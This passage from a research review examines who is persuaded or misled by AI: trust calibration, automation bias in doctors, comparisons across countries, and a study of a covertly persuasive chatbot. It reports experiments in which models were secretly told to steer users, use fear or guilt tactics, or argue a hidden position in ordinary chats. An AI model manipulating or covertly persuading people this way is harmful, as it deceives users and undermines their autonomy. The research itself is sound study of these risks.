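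The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give reason to doubt that the people who change their opinions most are also the easiest to move to action, as we would expect if some people were simply persuadable. In the second experiment, as in the first, they found no clear relationship between how much a persuasion strategy changed attitudes and how much it increased signing (a correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies). Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine several techniques.

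These correlations compare the average results of different strategies, each taken over about a thousand participants, so they can't show whether a person who changes their mind easily is also quick to act. The same individuals could have been the most responsive to every strategy on both measures.

The exploratory finding described earlier is more relevant. Opinions shifted mainly among non-supporters, while signing rose mainly among supporters. A woman who already fully supports protecting trees can't become more supportive, but a conversation may lead her to sign, so whether she counts as persuaded depends on whether a study measures attitudes or signatures. The researchers checked whether the lack of room at the top of the attitude scale explained the whole pattern and concluded that it did not. Information may change unconvinced people's minds, while those who already agree need a prompt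 to act.

Prior support is specific to one topic, so it can't be a general trait. A woman who supports protecting trees may oppose a petition against facial recognition, and an AI might then change her opinion without getting her signature. Trust in AI is more likely to carry over from one conversation to the next, but it doesn't necessarily make someone easier for a human canvasser to persuade.

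In the Talk2AI results, the measured features explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change but only 5.5% of the variation in how participants would split an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. This suggests that the two outcomes depend on different things, although opinions reported on a slider may simply be easier to predict than decisions about money.

To find out whether some people are persuadable in general, researchers would need to have the same participants discuss several topics with an AI, randomly assigning each conversation to be persuasive or neutral. They could then test whether the traits linked to larger effects on one topic were also linked to larger effects on the others, and whether this held for actions as well as opinions. Talk2AI followed the same people for four weeks, but each person discussed only one topic.

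## Following wrong advice from an AI

In most of the persuasion experiments described so far, an AI argued for a position in a single conversation. Many people instead ask the same assistant for answers day after day, so they could learn how often it is right. Reliance means acting on an adviser's answer, and it is well calibrated when people rely on the adviser only as far as its accuracy warrants. Reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude, because people can distrust an adviser and still follow its advice.

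Following wrong advice isn't always bad judgement. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person has probability p of being right, an AI has probability a, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the AI is the one who is right is

a(1 − p) ÷ [a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p]

This is above one half whenever a is greater than p. So the person should follow the AI if it is more accurate than they are on that kind of question, and otherwise keep their own answer. Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 90% of the time, even though this means accepting all of its mistakes.

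### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested calibration. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that students did only about as well as guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

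In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the last one, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and last question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
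|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure of own answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure of own answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: sure, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: sure, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The 123 psychology undergraduates in Experiment 1 discussed the questions with GPT-4.5. Those it had advised wrongly four times in a row relied on it less and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still switched to its answer. If they had switched at random, at a rate that matched their doubts, about 40% would have done so.

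Following an AI after it has made several errors may be less foolish than it looks. Suppose a student starts with as much trust in an AI as if she had seen it get 18 of 20 questions right. If it then gets four wrong, she would put its accuracy at 18 out of 24, or 75%. On a question she is unsure about, she might have a 60% chance of being right, so she should still follow the AI. Participants seem to have started with a high opinion of it. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin by trusting AI and lose that trust when they learn of its errors.

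When Experiment 2 removed the feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. Experiment 3 repeated the comparison with 420 undergraduates, randomly assigned to get feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by using, as the last question, the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer for an AI that had always been right, and 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points, so it doesn't show that a bad record makes an AI more persuasive. But the result makes it unlikely that people judged the AI's reliability well without feedback.

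Feedback cut reliance on the bad adviser by 27 points, but it also raised reliance on the good one by 29, and in the last conversation the good adviser was wrong too. Participants with the good adviser had reason to switch to its answer, since they had seen it get four answers right while two of their own four confident answers were wrong. But an assistant with a real record of accuracy is therefore in a better position to mislead people later.

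Even without feedback, participants noticed some falsehoods. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet people whose AI had been wrong in all four conversations relied on it no less in the last one. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. Outside the laboratory, people who take financial or career advice may wait years for the result, and even then they may not know whether the advice was to blame.

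The AI's explanations mattered a great deal. In Experiment 3, 42% of participants who had a conversation with the AI switched in the end, compared with 17% of those who saw only a message stating which answer it recommended. Weak explanations may also be why the human advisers in Experiment 4, who were other participants, did poorly. They often couldn't explain the right answer even when they had it, and a record of being right barely increased people's reliance on them.

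Participants earned nothing for being right, so they may have given in more easily than they would have with something at stake. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but that neither changed their decisions about donating when those decisions had real consequences. Donating money is very different from answering a physics question, so this is only a reason for caution. Jones and colleagues may also have underestimated how easily people accept false answers, because GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up defending a false answer, which it almost never did with a true one.

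### Who gave way

In all four experiments, people who were less sure of their answers were easier to persuade. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI's record couldn't affect the comparison between true and false answers, and found that each extra 10 points of confidence reduced the odds of being persuaded by about 18%.

More confident people were harder to talk out of their original answer, but mainly when that answer was right. Among people who were right, the estimated chance of being talked out of their answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among those who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. The gap between the two groups was almost zero at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%.

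However, participants gave only about a fifth of their answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Confidence also varies from question to question, so it is more useful for identifying when a person is easy to mislead than which people are.

Of the ten traits on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion, need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) was the most closely related to resistance. The AI's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this trait. Someone one standard deviation above average would therefore give way about 8 points less often than someone one standard deviation below, a much smaller difference than the one linked to confidence. After a correction for testing ten traits, this result just missed significance (p = 0.054), though the result for changes in confidence remained significant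 (p = 0.009). Only the undergraduates answered this questionnaire, so it provides no evidence about whether older people who enjoy thinking are also harder to mislead.

Participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were slightly more accurate on those subjects but no harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues suggest that a willingness to think carefully may protect people more than expertise does.

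The design was a poor test of expertise, though. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". The researchers also chose each person's discussion questions so that about half were ones the person had got wrong. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the person was especially unsure about. A student who knew a lot of physics would have discussed questions where that knowledge had failed, which removes much of the advantage expertise would normally bring.

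### Why thinking hard might help or hurt

Carrillo and colleagues found the opposite in Talk2AI, the four-week Italian study described earlier, where people with a higher need for cognition changed their opinions more.

One possible explanation is that thinking hard makes people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, many of the AI's arguments supported false answers, and someone who worked through the reasoning had a chance of finding the mistake. In Talk2AI, people discussed broad issues. The AI had no false answer to defend and was instructed to point out fallacies in what the participant had written. A person who carefully considers a fair criticism may well change their mind.

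If this is right, people who enjoy thinking should resist false answers more than others do, but not true ones. The 3.9-point estimate averages over both kinds, so it can't show whether this happens. The difference between facts and opinions isn't enough by itself either, because thoughtful people can also find flaws in bad arguments about policy.

The two projects also measured different outcomes. Jones and colleagues recorded whether people switched answers, while Talk2AI used people's own ratings, which reflect how influenced they felt more than whether their beliefs changed in a lasting way. People who enjoy thinking may be more willing to acknowledge a good point without abandoning their position.

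The wording of the questionnaires may partly explain these opposite results. All three items that Jones and colleagues used describe a dislike of thinking, such as preferring tasks that require little thought. Someone who tends to agree with whatever they read would therefore score low on need for cognition, and might also agree with the AI. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) lists six items, four of which describe enjoying difficult problems. The same person would tend to score high there, and might also give a high rating for opinion change. A general habit of agreeing could thus produce both results, even if enjoying thought had no effect. Researchers could check this by using equal numbers of positive and negative items in both kinds of experiment.

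Differences between the samples are a less convincing explanation. American psychology students probably vary less in need for cognition than Italian adults do, but that would make an effect harder to detect and wouldn't reverse it. Dropout could matter more. Of the 2,644 people who registered for Talk2AI, only 770 completed everything and passed the quality checks. People who disliked thinking but still completed four weeks of compulsory writing were unusual in some other way.

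The result from Jones and colleagues is the better guide to the narrower question of who resists wrong advice, because they compared people's answers before and after the conversation. But the advantage they found is small and shouldn't be treated as general protection against persuasion by AI.

### Doctors given faulty advice

Doctors are a better test of expertise than students who rate their own knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

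Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three sound recommendations that both groups received helped them equally, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that looking at the AI's advice was optional, but about 70% of doctors in each group did so.

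The course didn't make doctors immune to wrong advice, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The comparison group also received good AI advice rather than no advice. Some of the gap may come from the help that the doctors given wrong advice missed, not from harm caused by believing the errors.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

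| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to reach the right answer, though they still failed more than half the time. When it was right, the three groups did almost equally well. A hospital that checked its staff only when the AI was working well might not notice how much its less experienced doctors depended on it.

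These failure rates may not apply to ordinary work, where people would soon stop using an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists used a much more accurate system. It was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the researchers found that in 12 of those 120, or 10%, a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error. The rate was probably somewhat higher among readings the pathologists would otherwise have got right, because they would have got some of the other 108 wrong even without the AI.

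How an AI presents its advice can affect experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians became more accurate with help from an LLM, rising from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a cited source seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted its correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such a source. But physicians who had been right resisted its wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with such a source, compared with 92% without one.

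These rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.0 without a supporting source and 0.35 with one. With a source, the physicians were much more willing to accept advice and worse at telling good advice from bad. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so those who already found the advice convincing may have been more likely to say that it did. Explanations aren't a reliable remedy either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

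Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to an LLM. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. A doctor who ignored the LLM would have seemed hard to fool in a study where its advice was wrong, but would have made more mistakes on these cases than one who followed it.

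### Inside and outside one's field

Experts can compare an AI's answer with their own. A radiologist who reads 90% of mammograms correctly should usually overrule an AI that is right 80% of the time. If she asks the same AI about tax law, where she can do little better than guess, she should usually follow it, and she will then accept its mistakes as readily as anyone else. She may be just as intelligent and careful in both cases, but she doesn't know enough about tax law to check the answer.

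Whether experts form their own answer before seeing the AI's may also matter, because those who read the AI's diagnosis first may never fully work out their own. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but were more susceptible when its output came early.

In their own field, experts also get the kind of feedback that participants needed in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A radiologist can learn from biopsy results that an AI tends to miss a certain kind of tumour. She is much less likely to learn that its tax advice was wrong. A good record on mammograms might even mislead her into expecting equally good tax advice from the AI.

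None of these trials tested the same professionals inside and outside their field, so this explanation is still partly conjecture. It also doesn't establish how far the results for doctors apply to lawyers, engineers or accountants. If it is right, doctors and lawyers given the same faulty medical and legal advice should each resist it better in their own subject. If resistance instead comes from a general skill in handling AI, the same people should do better in both subjects.

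People who can't judge an answer themselves may still be able to get a second opinion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations again contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on how three other LLMs rated the recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal gave them some of the case-by-case feedback that advice usually lacks, but it would be less useful against errors that all the models shared.

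## Country, language and culture

Many of the experiments described so far took place in a single country, often the United States or the United Kingdom. When researchers run the same test in several countries, the average results often differ. A country's average depends on much besides its culture, so a difference does not by itself show that one nation is more gullible than another. Participants in one country may be working in a second language, or they may have used AI more, trust institutions less or hold firmer opinions on the topic. The averages can also differ because the people who sign up are younger or better educated in one country than in another, even if people of the same age and education respond identically everywhere.

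### "Human or Not?" in France and India

In the online game "Human or Not?", people guessed whether they had chatted with a person or a bot. Players in France were right 71.3% of the time, and players in India 63.5%. According to AI21 Labs, these were the best and worst scores among the countries that played most, and the overall average was 68%. The company analysed two million conversations, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

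Language might explain some of it. The game accepted only Latin letters and emojis, to encourage English, and the bots had instructions to play characters who spoke only English. Jannai and colleagues report that players learned to expose bots by switching languages, because a bot would understand the message and respond correctly while claiming to know only English. A French speaker could do this by typing ordinary French, but a Hindi speaker had to spell Hindi in Latin letters.

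Many French players also seem to have shared a joke, a French question from a TikTok trend that was among the most common messages in the whole game. In conversations about social media trends, players recognised 79.7% of humans and 55.4% of bots, compared with 73% and 60% in general. The overall average of 68% implies that about 62% of partners were human. With that mix, a player who always asked about trends would have been right about 70% of the time, which is most of the way from the average to the French score. Not every French player asked the question, so it can explain only part of the French lead, but that part would reflect a passing joke rather than a cultural trait.

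The mix of human and bot partners may also have differed. Players identified humans more easily than bots, so each extra ten percentage points of bots would lower an average player's score by 1.3 points. If fewer people were online during Indian evenings, players there might have met more bots, though this could hardly explain the whole gap. A fairer comparison would use bots that speak each player's language, and would match players on age and experience with AI.

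### Fake voices, faces and articles in three countries

*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a fair comparison. It surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in the summer of 2022 and analysed the answers of 2,609. Each participant judged about 30 voice recordings, faces or news articles, half of them AI-made, on a scale from "definitely non-human" to "definitely human". The recordings and articles were in the country's language, and everyone who judged faces saw the same set.

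| Medium and country | Accuracy | Real items rated human | Fakes rated human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voices, US | 50.6% | 74% | 72% | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Voices, Germany | 59.2% | 77% | 59% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Voices, China | 51.7% | 58% | 55% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Faces, US | 48.6% | 74% | 78% | −0.11 | 0.71 |
| Faces, Germany | 45.9% | 71% | 79% | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Faces, China | 49.9% | 61% | 61% | 0.00 | 0.28 |
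| Articles, US | 51.5% | 73% | 70% | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Articles, Germany | 54.5% | 68% | 59% | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Articles, China | 52.5% | 68% | 63% | 0.14 | 0.39 |

The last two columns, sensitivity and response bias, are calculated from the unrounded rates. Sensitivity was close to zero nearly everywhere. The main exception was the German voices, and Frank and colleagues suspect the recordings were the cause, because the German fakes sounded noisier and more "robotic" than the others. The quality of the fakes may also have made the German articles easier, since the language model was probably trained on less German text. On faces, where everyone judged the same items, the Germans did worst.

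Countries differed more clearly in response bias, or how readily people judged a face to be real. Americans judged 78% of the fake faces to be real, compared with 61% for Chinese participants. But the Chinese participants also mistook more of the genuine photographs for fakes, and neither group could tell real faces from fake ones.

Even this difference may not be cultural. Only 2.5% of the Chinese participants were 65 or older, compared with 26% in each of the other countries. The Chinese participants were also more educated: 67% were highly educated, compared with 54% of the Americans and 32% of the Germans. The percentages in the table include only answers on the "human" side of the scale, so people who often chose the midpoint, "unsure", would look suspicious when they were undecided.

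The personal traits that Frank and colleagues measured mostly shifted response bias as well. In all three media, people with more trust in others were better at recognising real items and worse at recognising fakes. People who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test showed the opposite pattern. In both cases, the gain on one kind of item roughly offset the loss on the other. In the headline research, by contrast, analytical thinkers were better at telling true from false. People who said they knew more about deepfakes tended to answer "machine" for faces and articles but "human" for voices, and the four measures of media literacy were linked to bias in different directions.

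Age made a substantial difference only for the German voices, where the estimated chance of a correct answer fell from about 69% in the youngest group to 51% in the oldest. These were the only fakes that many people could detect, so they were the only ones on which younger people could do much better.

A trait that matters within countries may not explain the differences between them. Trusting people were more likely to call things human-made, yet the Chinese sample had the highest average trust and the weakest tendency to do so. Cognitive reflection scores fit the differences between countries better, averaging 1.49 out of 3 in the Chinese sample, 1.04 in the German and 0.49 in the American. These gaps in scores could easily be due to who signed up, since the Chinese sample was highly educated.

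In the study by Frank and colleagues, the Germans scored highest on "holistic" thinking, a tendency to attend more to the relationships between things than to the things themselves. Psychologists associate this tendency with East Asia, and the researchers had also expected a divide between East and West.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison for persuasion. Before three national elections, participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100 and said what mattered most to them in choosing. They then had a short conversation with an AI that argued for a randomly assigned candidate, and rated their preference again. The study also included an experiment on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts.

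The table shows how far apart the two AIs left people who started with the same views. It covers only the standard version of the AI and, for Massachusetts, only people who started without a strong opinion.

| Vote | Participants | Gap between opposing AIs (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
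| Polish president, 2025 | 523 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, 2024 | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

These gaps combine the effects of two AIs persuading in opposite directions, so they are larger than the effect of a single AI. If both effects were equal, one AI would have moved Americans by about 1.5 points and Canadians by about 5. The share of people who said they would vote for a given candidate also differed less between the two AIs in the United States, by two or three percentage points, than in the other countries, where it differed by six to ten.

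The difference between the United States and the other two countries is too large to be due to chance, but culture is a poor explanation for it. Canada resembles the United States more than it resembles Poland in most respects, yet its result matched Poland's. Americans were also easy to move on the ballot measure, including those who had already taken a side. Among strong opponents of legalisation, talking with an AI that favoured it raised support by 14.8 points (interval 6.0 to 23.7) compared with a neutral chat.

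A more likely reason is that Americans had already heard most of what an AI could tell them about Donald Trump and, to a lesser extent, Kamala Harris. The researchers suggest this as one possibility in their replies to reviewers, published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). Other results from the experiments support it. When the AI was told not to use facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. If much of the persuasion comes from facts, an AI should have less effect on people who already know them.

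American preferences were also more settled. Statistical models that relied mainly on people's starting preferences explained 94% of the variation in final preferences in the United States, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a higher figure partly reflects people changing their preferences less, and it also rises when more people start with extreme preferences.

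However, half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, while the Canadian and Polish ones were about policy. The published estimates imply a gap of about 3.8 points for American policy conversations and 2.0 for those about personal qualities, so comparing only policy conversations narrows the difference between countries but leaves most of it. The American AI also had to persuade opponents to prefer its candidate while discouraging them from voting, which may have muddled its message. Canada and Poland also have more than two main parties, so voters there may be less attached to one side.

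Average trust in AI doesn't explain the pattern. It was 54 out of 100 in the American sample, 42 in the Canadian and 58 in the Polish, yet the Canadians were persuaded about as much as the Poles. When Lin and colleagues explored which traits were related to persuasion within each country, trust in AI was the most important in Canada and age was the most important in Poland, where older people were persuaded less. Across the experiments, people who were more involved in politics were also persuaded less, which again suggests that AI has less effect on those who already know the arguments.

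Testing persuasion on the same unfamiliar issue in all three countries would help separate the effect of culture from that of prior knowledge. If Americans then changed their views as much as Canadians and Poles did, the small effect in 2024 would seem specific to that election.

### Manipulation in the United Kingdom, the United States and India

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest study to include a non-Western country. It tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 3,590 people in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. One version was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while another was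 told only not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that favoured one option.

The model beat the cards most clearly on investments, less clearly on policy and least on health. On health, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. This may be due as much to the cards as to the topic, because the health cards posed as reviews from ordinary users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. On policy, the two versions were about equally effective, even though manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other.

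Results differed between countries for every outcome and every subject. India differed from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between the latter two showed no significant difference. On health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to take a step such as signing a petition and to give up part of their bonus, but their beliefs strengthened less often. They would therefore seem easier to influence if a study measured only actions, but harder if it measured only opinions.

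These comparisons can't show where the AI was most effective, because they combine everyone in a country, including the third who only read cards. Suppose 50% of Indians who read cards would sign a petition, compared with 55% of those who talked with the AI, and the British figures were 20% and 35%. Overall, 53% of Indians and 30% of Britons would sign, so India would seem far more susceptible, even though the AI would have added only 5 percentage points there and 15 in Britain.

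The relevant question is whether the AI's advantage over the cards differs between countries. If participants were spread evenly across the three subjects, the study could reliably detect a difference between India and Britain in the AI's effect on signing only if that difference was at least about 13 points.

The tasks differed slightly too. Participants in each country discussed different policies, with farm subsidies among the topics in India. In the policy task, participants could donate from a bonus of $3 in the United States and ₹180, or about $2, in India. In the investment task, Americans could stake $1 and Indians ₹180. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not hold in another, which is a good reason to test AI systems where people will use them. But this doesn't mean that Indians are easier or harder for an AI to manipulate.

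### Other regions and languages

None of these studies reports results for a country in Africa or Latin America. Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier research on AI persuasion relied mainly on American and British participants, so the inclusion of India is recent.

It is hard to predict how susceptible speakers of languages with little text for AI to learn from would be. Clumsy writing might give an AI away, as the robotic voices did in German. But a language doesn't need a large share of the training data for its speakers to be fooled. Frank and colleagues point out that only 0.16% of the documents used to train the original GPT-3 were in Chinese, compared with 93.69% in English, yet Chinese readers were barely better than Americans at spotting its articles. The newer model in the Finnish experiment described earlier could already imitate everyday spoken Finnish. Speakers of languages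 with far less text than Chinese or Finnish may be harder to fool for now.

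## Who meets AI persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all the persuasion experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk with an AI about a topic the researchers had chosen. Outside an experiment, someone an AI could easily persuade may never discuss politics with one. So the people who change their minds most in experiments may not be those who change them most in ordinary life.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

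Political scientists faced this problem long before chatbots. In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, John Zaller explained opinion change in two steps. A person must first receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accept it. Zaller (2012) credits this model to earlier research, including a 1968 work by the psychologist William McGuire.

Attention to politics affects the two steps in opposite ways. People who follow politics closely are much more likely to receive political messages, as *Testing the RAS Model*, a study of the 1988 Canadian election, explains. But they are also better at resisting them. According to the summary *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings only if they know enough to notice the conflict. The chance that someone changes their mind is

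P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept once received)

The table applies this to three groups, with invented numbers.

| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it once received | Change their minds | Change if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% | 60% |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

The middle-attention group changes its mind most in ordinary life, but the low-attention group changes most in an experiment that delivers the message to everyone. The ranking also depends on how intense a campaign is. If a presidential campaign reached 50% of the low-attention group and 60% of the middle group, 30% of the low-attention group and 24% of the middle group would change their minds.

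Chatbot users, unlike television viewers or leaflet readers, usually choose the subject. A chatbot can persuade someone about a policy only if the conversation gives it a chance to and it takes that chance, so exposure depends on what people use chatbots for as well as how closely they follow politics.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much AI persuasion changes people's views under these conditions. The researchers built their own chatbot platform, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks, and paid them $4 for each week in which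 they had at least ten conversations.

For 1,422 participants, the chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other 1,738 used the chatbot without this instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of these participants to have a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey, which 81% of the 632 answered.

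| Effect compared with no persuasion | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Opinion, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Share taking the AI's side on a $1,500 monthly payment (95% interval) | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Feeling that the AI was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

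The effect on the covert group is barely distinguishable from zero, and the weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no effect. The chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income in their conversations, so the researchers gave all participants an economic news story and suggested economic topics to discuss. Even so, basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the covert group. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

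Rarity explains only part of the weak effect. Some of the chatbot's mentions of basic income didn't argue the side it had been assigned, so Velez and colleagues counted people who had at least one conversation in which it did. The secret instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

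with an interval of about 0.00 to 0.14. Had the covert conversations been as persuasive as the open one, the effect across the whole covert group would have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18.

The covert arguments were much shorter. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a participant might have met the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. Among the 24% of respondents who had a suitable opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.10. But this compares people who chose to discuss different things at different times, so it doesn't prove that the effect fades. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so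 the experiment can't show how much of the open conversation's large effect would have lasted.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that covert arguments can work better when people are already discussing the subject. Participants were paid to talk with the chatbot about social media. It was secretly instructed to argue to some of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable by nine weeks.

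These results may not describe chatbot users in general. The researchers invited 4.97 million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Of the participants, 51% were Democrats and 16% were Republicans. The consent form also told participants that they might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more suspicious. On the other hand, the researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they would expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues.

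### Whom the covert chatbot moved

The covert effect was larger among people who had used the platform most before the persuasion began, and among those who had reported using AI moderately before the study. Most differences between subgroups were not statistically significant. The researchers examined 17 subgroups, so a few high estimates are expected by chance. If experience with AI made people steadily easier or harder to persuade, the effect should have been largest among the heaviest or lightest earlier users of AI, not the moderate ones.

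People who trusted the platform moved by 0.060 standard deviations, and those who didn't moved by 0.021. This fits the conspiracy experiments described earlier, where people who trusted AI more tended to change their beliefs more, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.13 for the difference, so trust could have mattered a great deal or not at all. An experiment would need about ten times as many participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04.

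The researchers also found no larger effect among people who had more chances to encounter the arguments. They estimated those chances from each person's conversations before the persuasion began. The third with the most chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. This is weak evidence that extra exposure adds nothing. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiment would usually have failed to detect.

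How often people encounter AI persuasion might affect which group looks easier to persuade. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income more than opponents (0.42 versus 0.22 standard deviations), but the covert chatbot moved opponents more (0.057 versus 0.022). Arguments for basic income were easier to fit into ordinary conversations than arguments against it, so opponents encountered the topic more often. The difference between the groups with the covert chatbot is small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results.

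Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that wanted a larger persuasive effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and more users would probably notice.

### How often people discuss elections with chatbots

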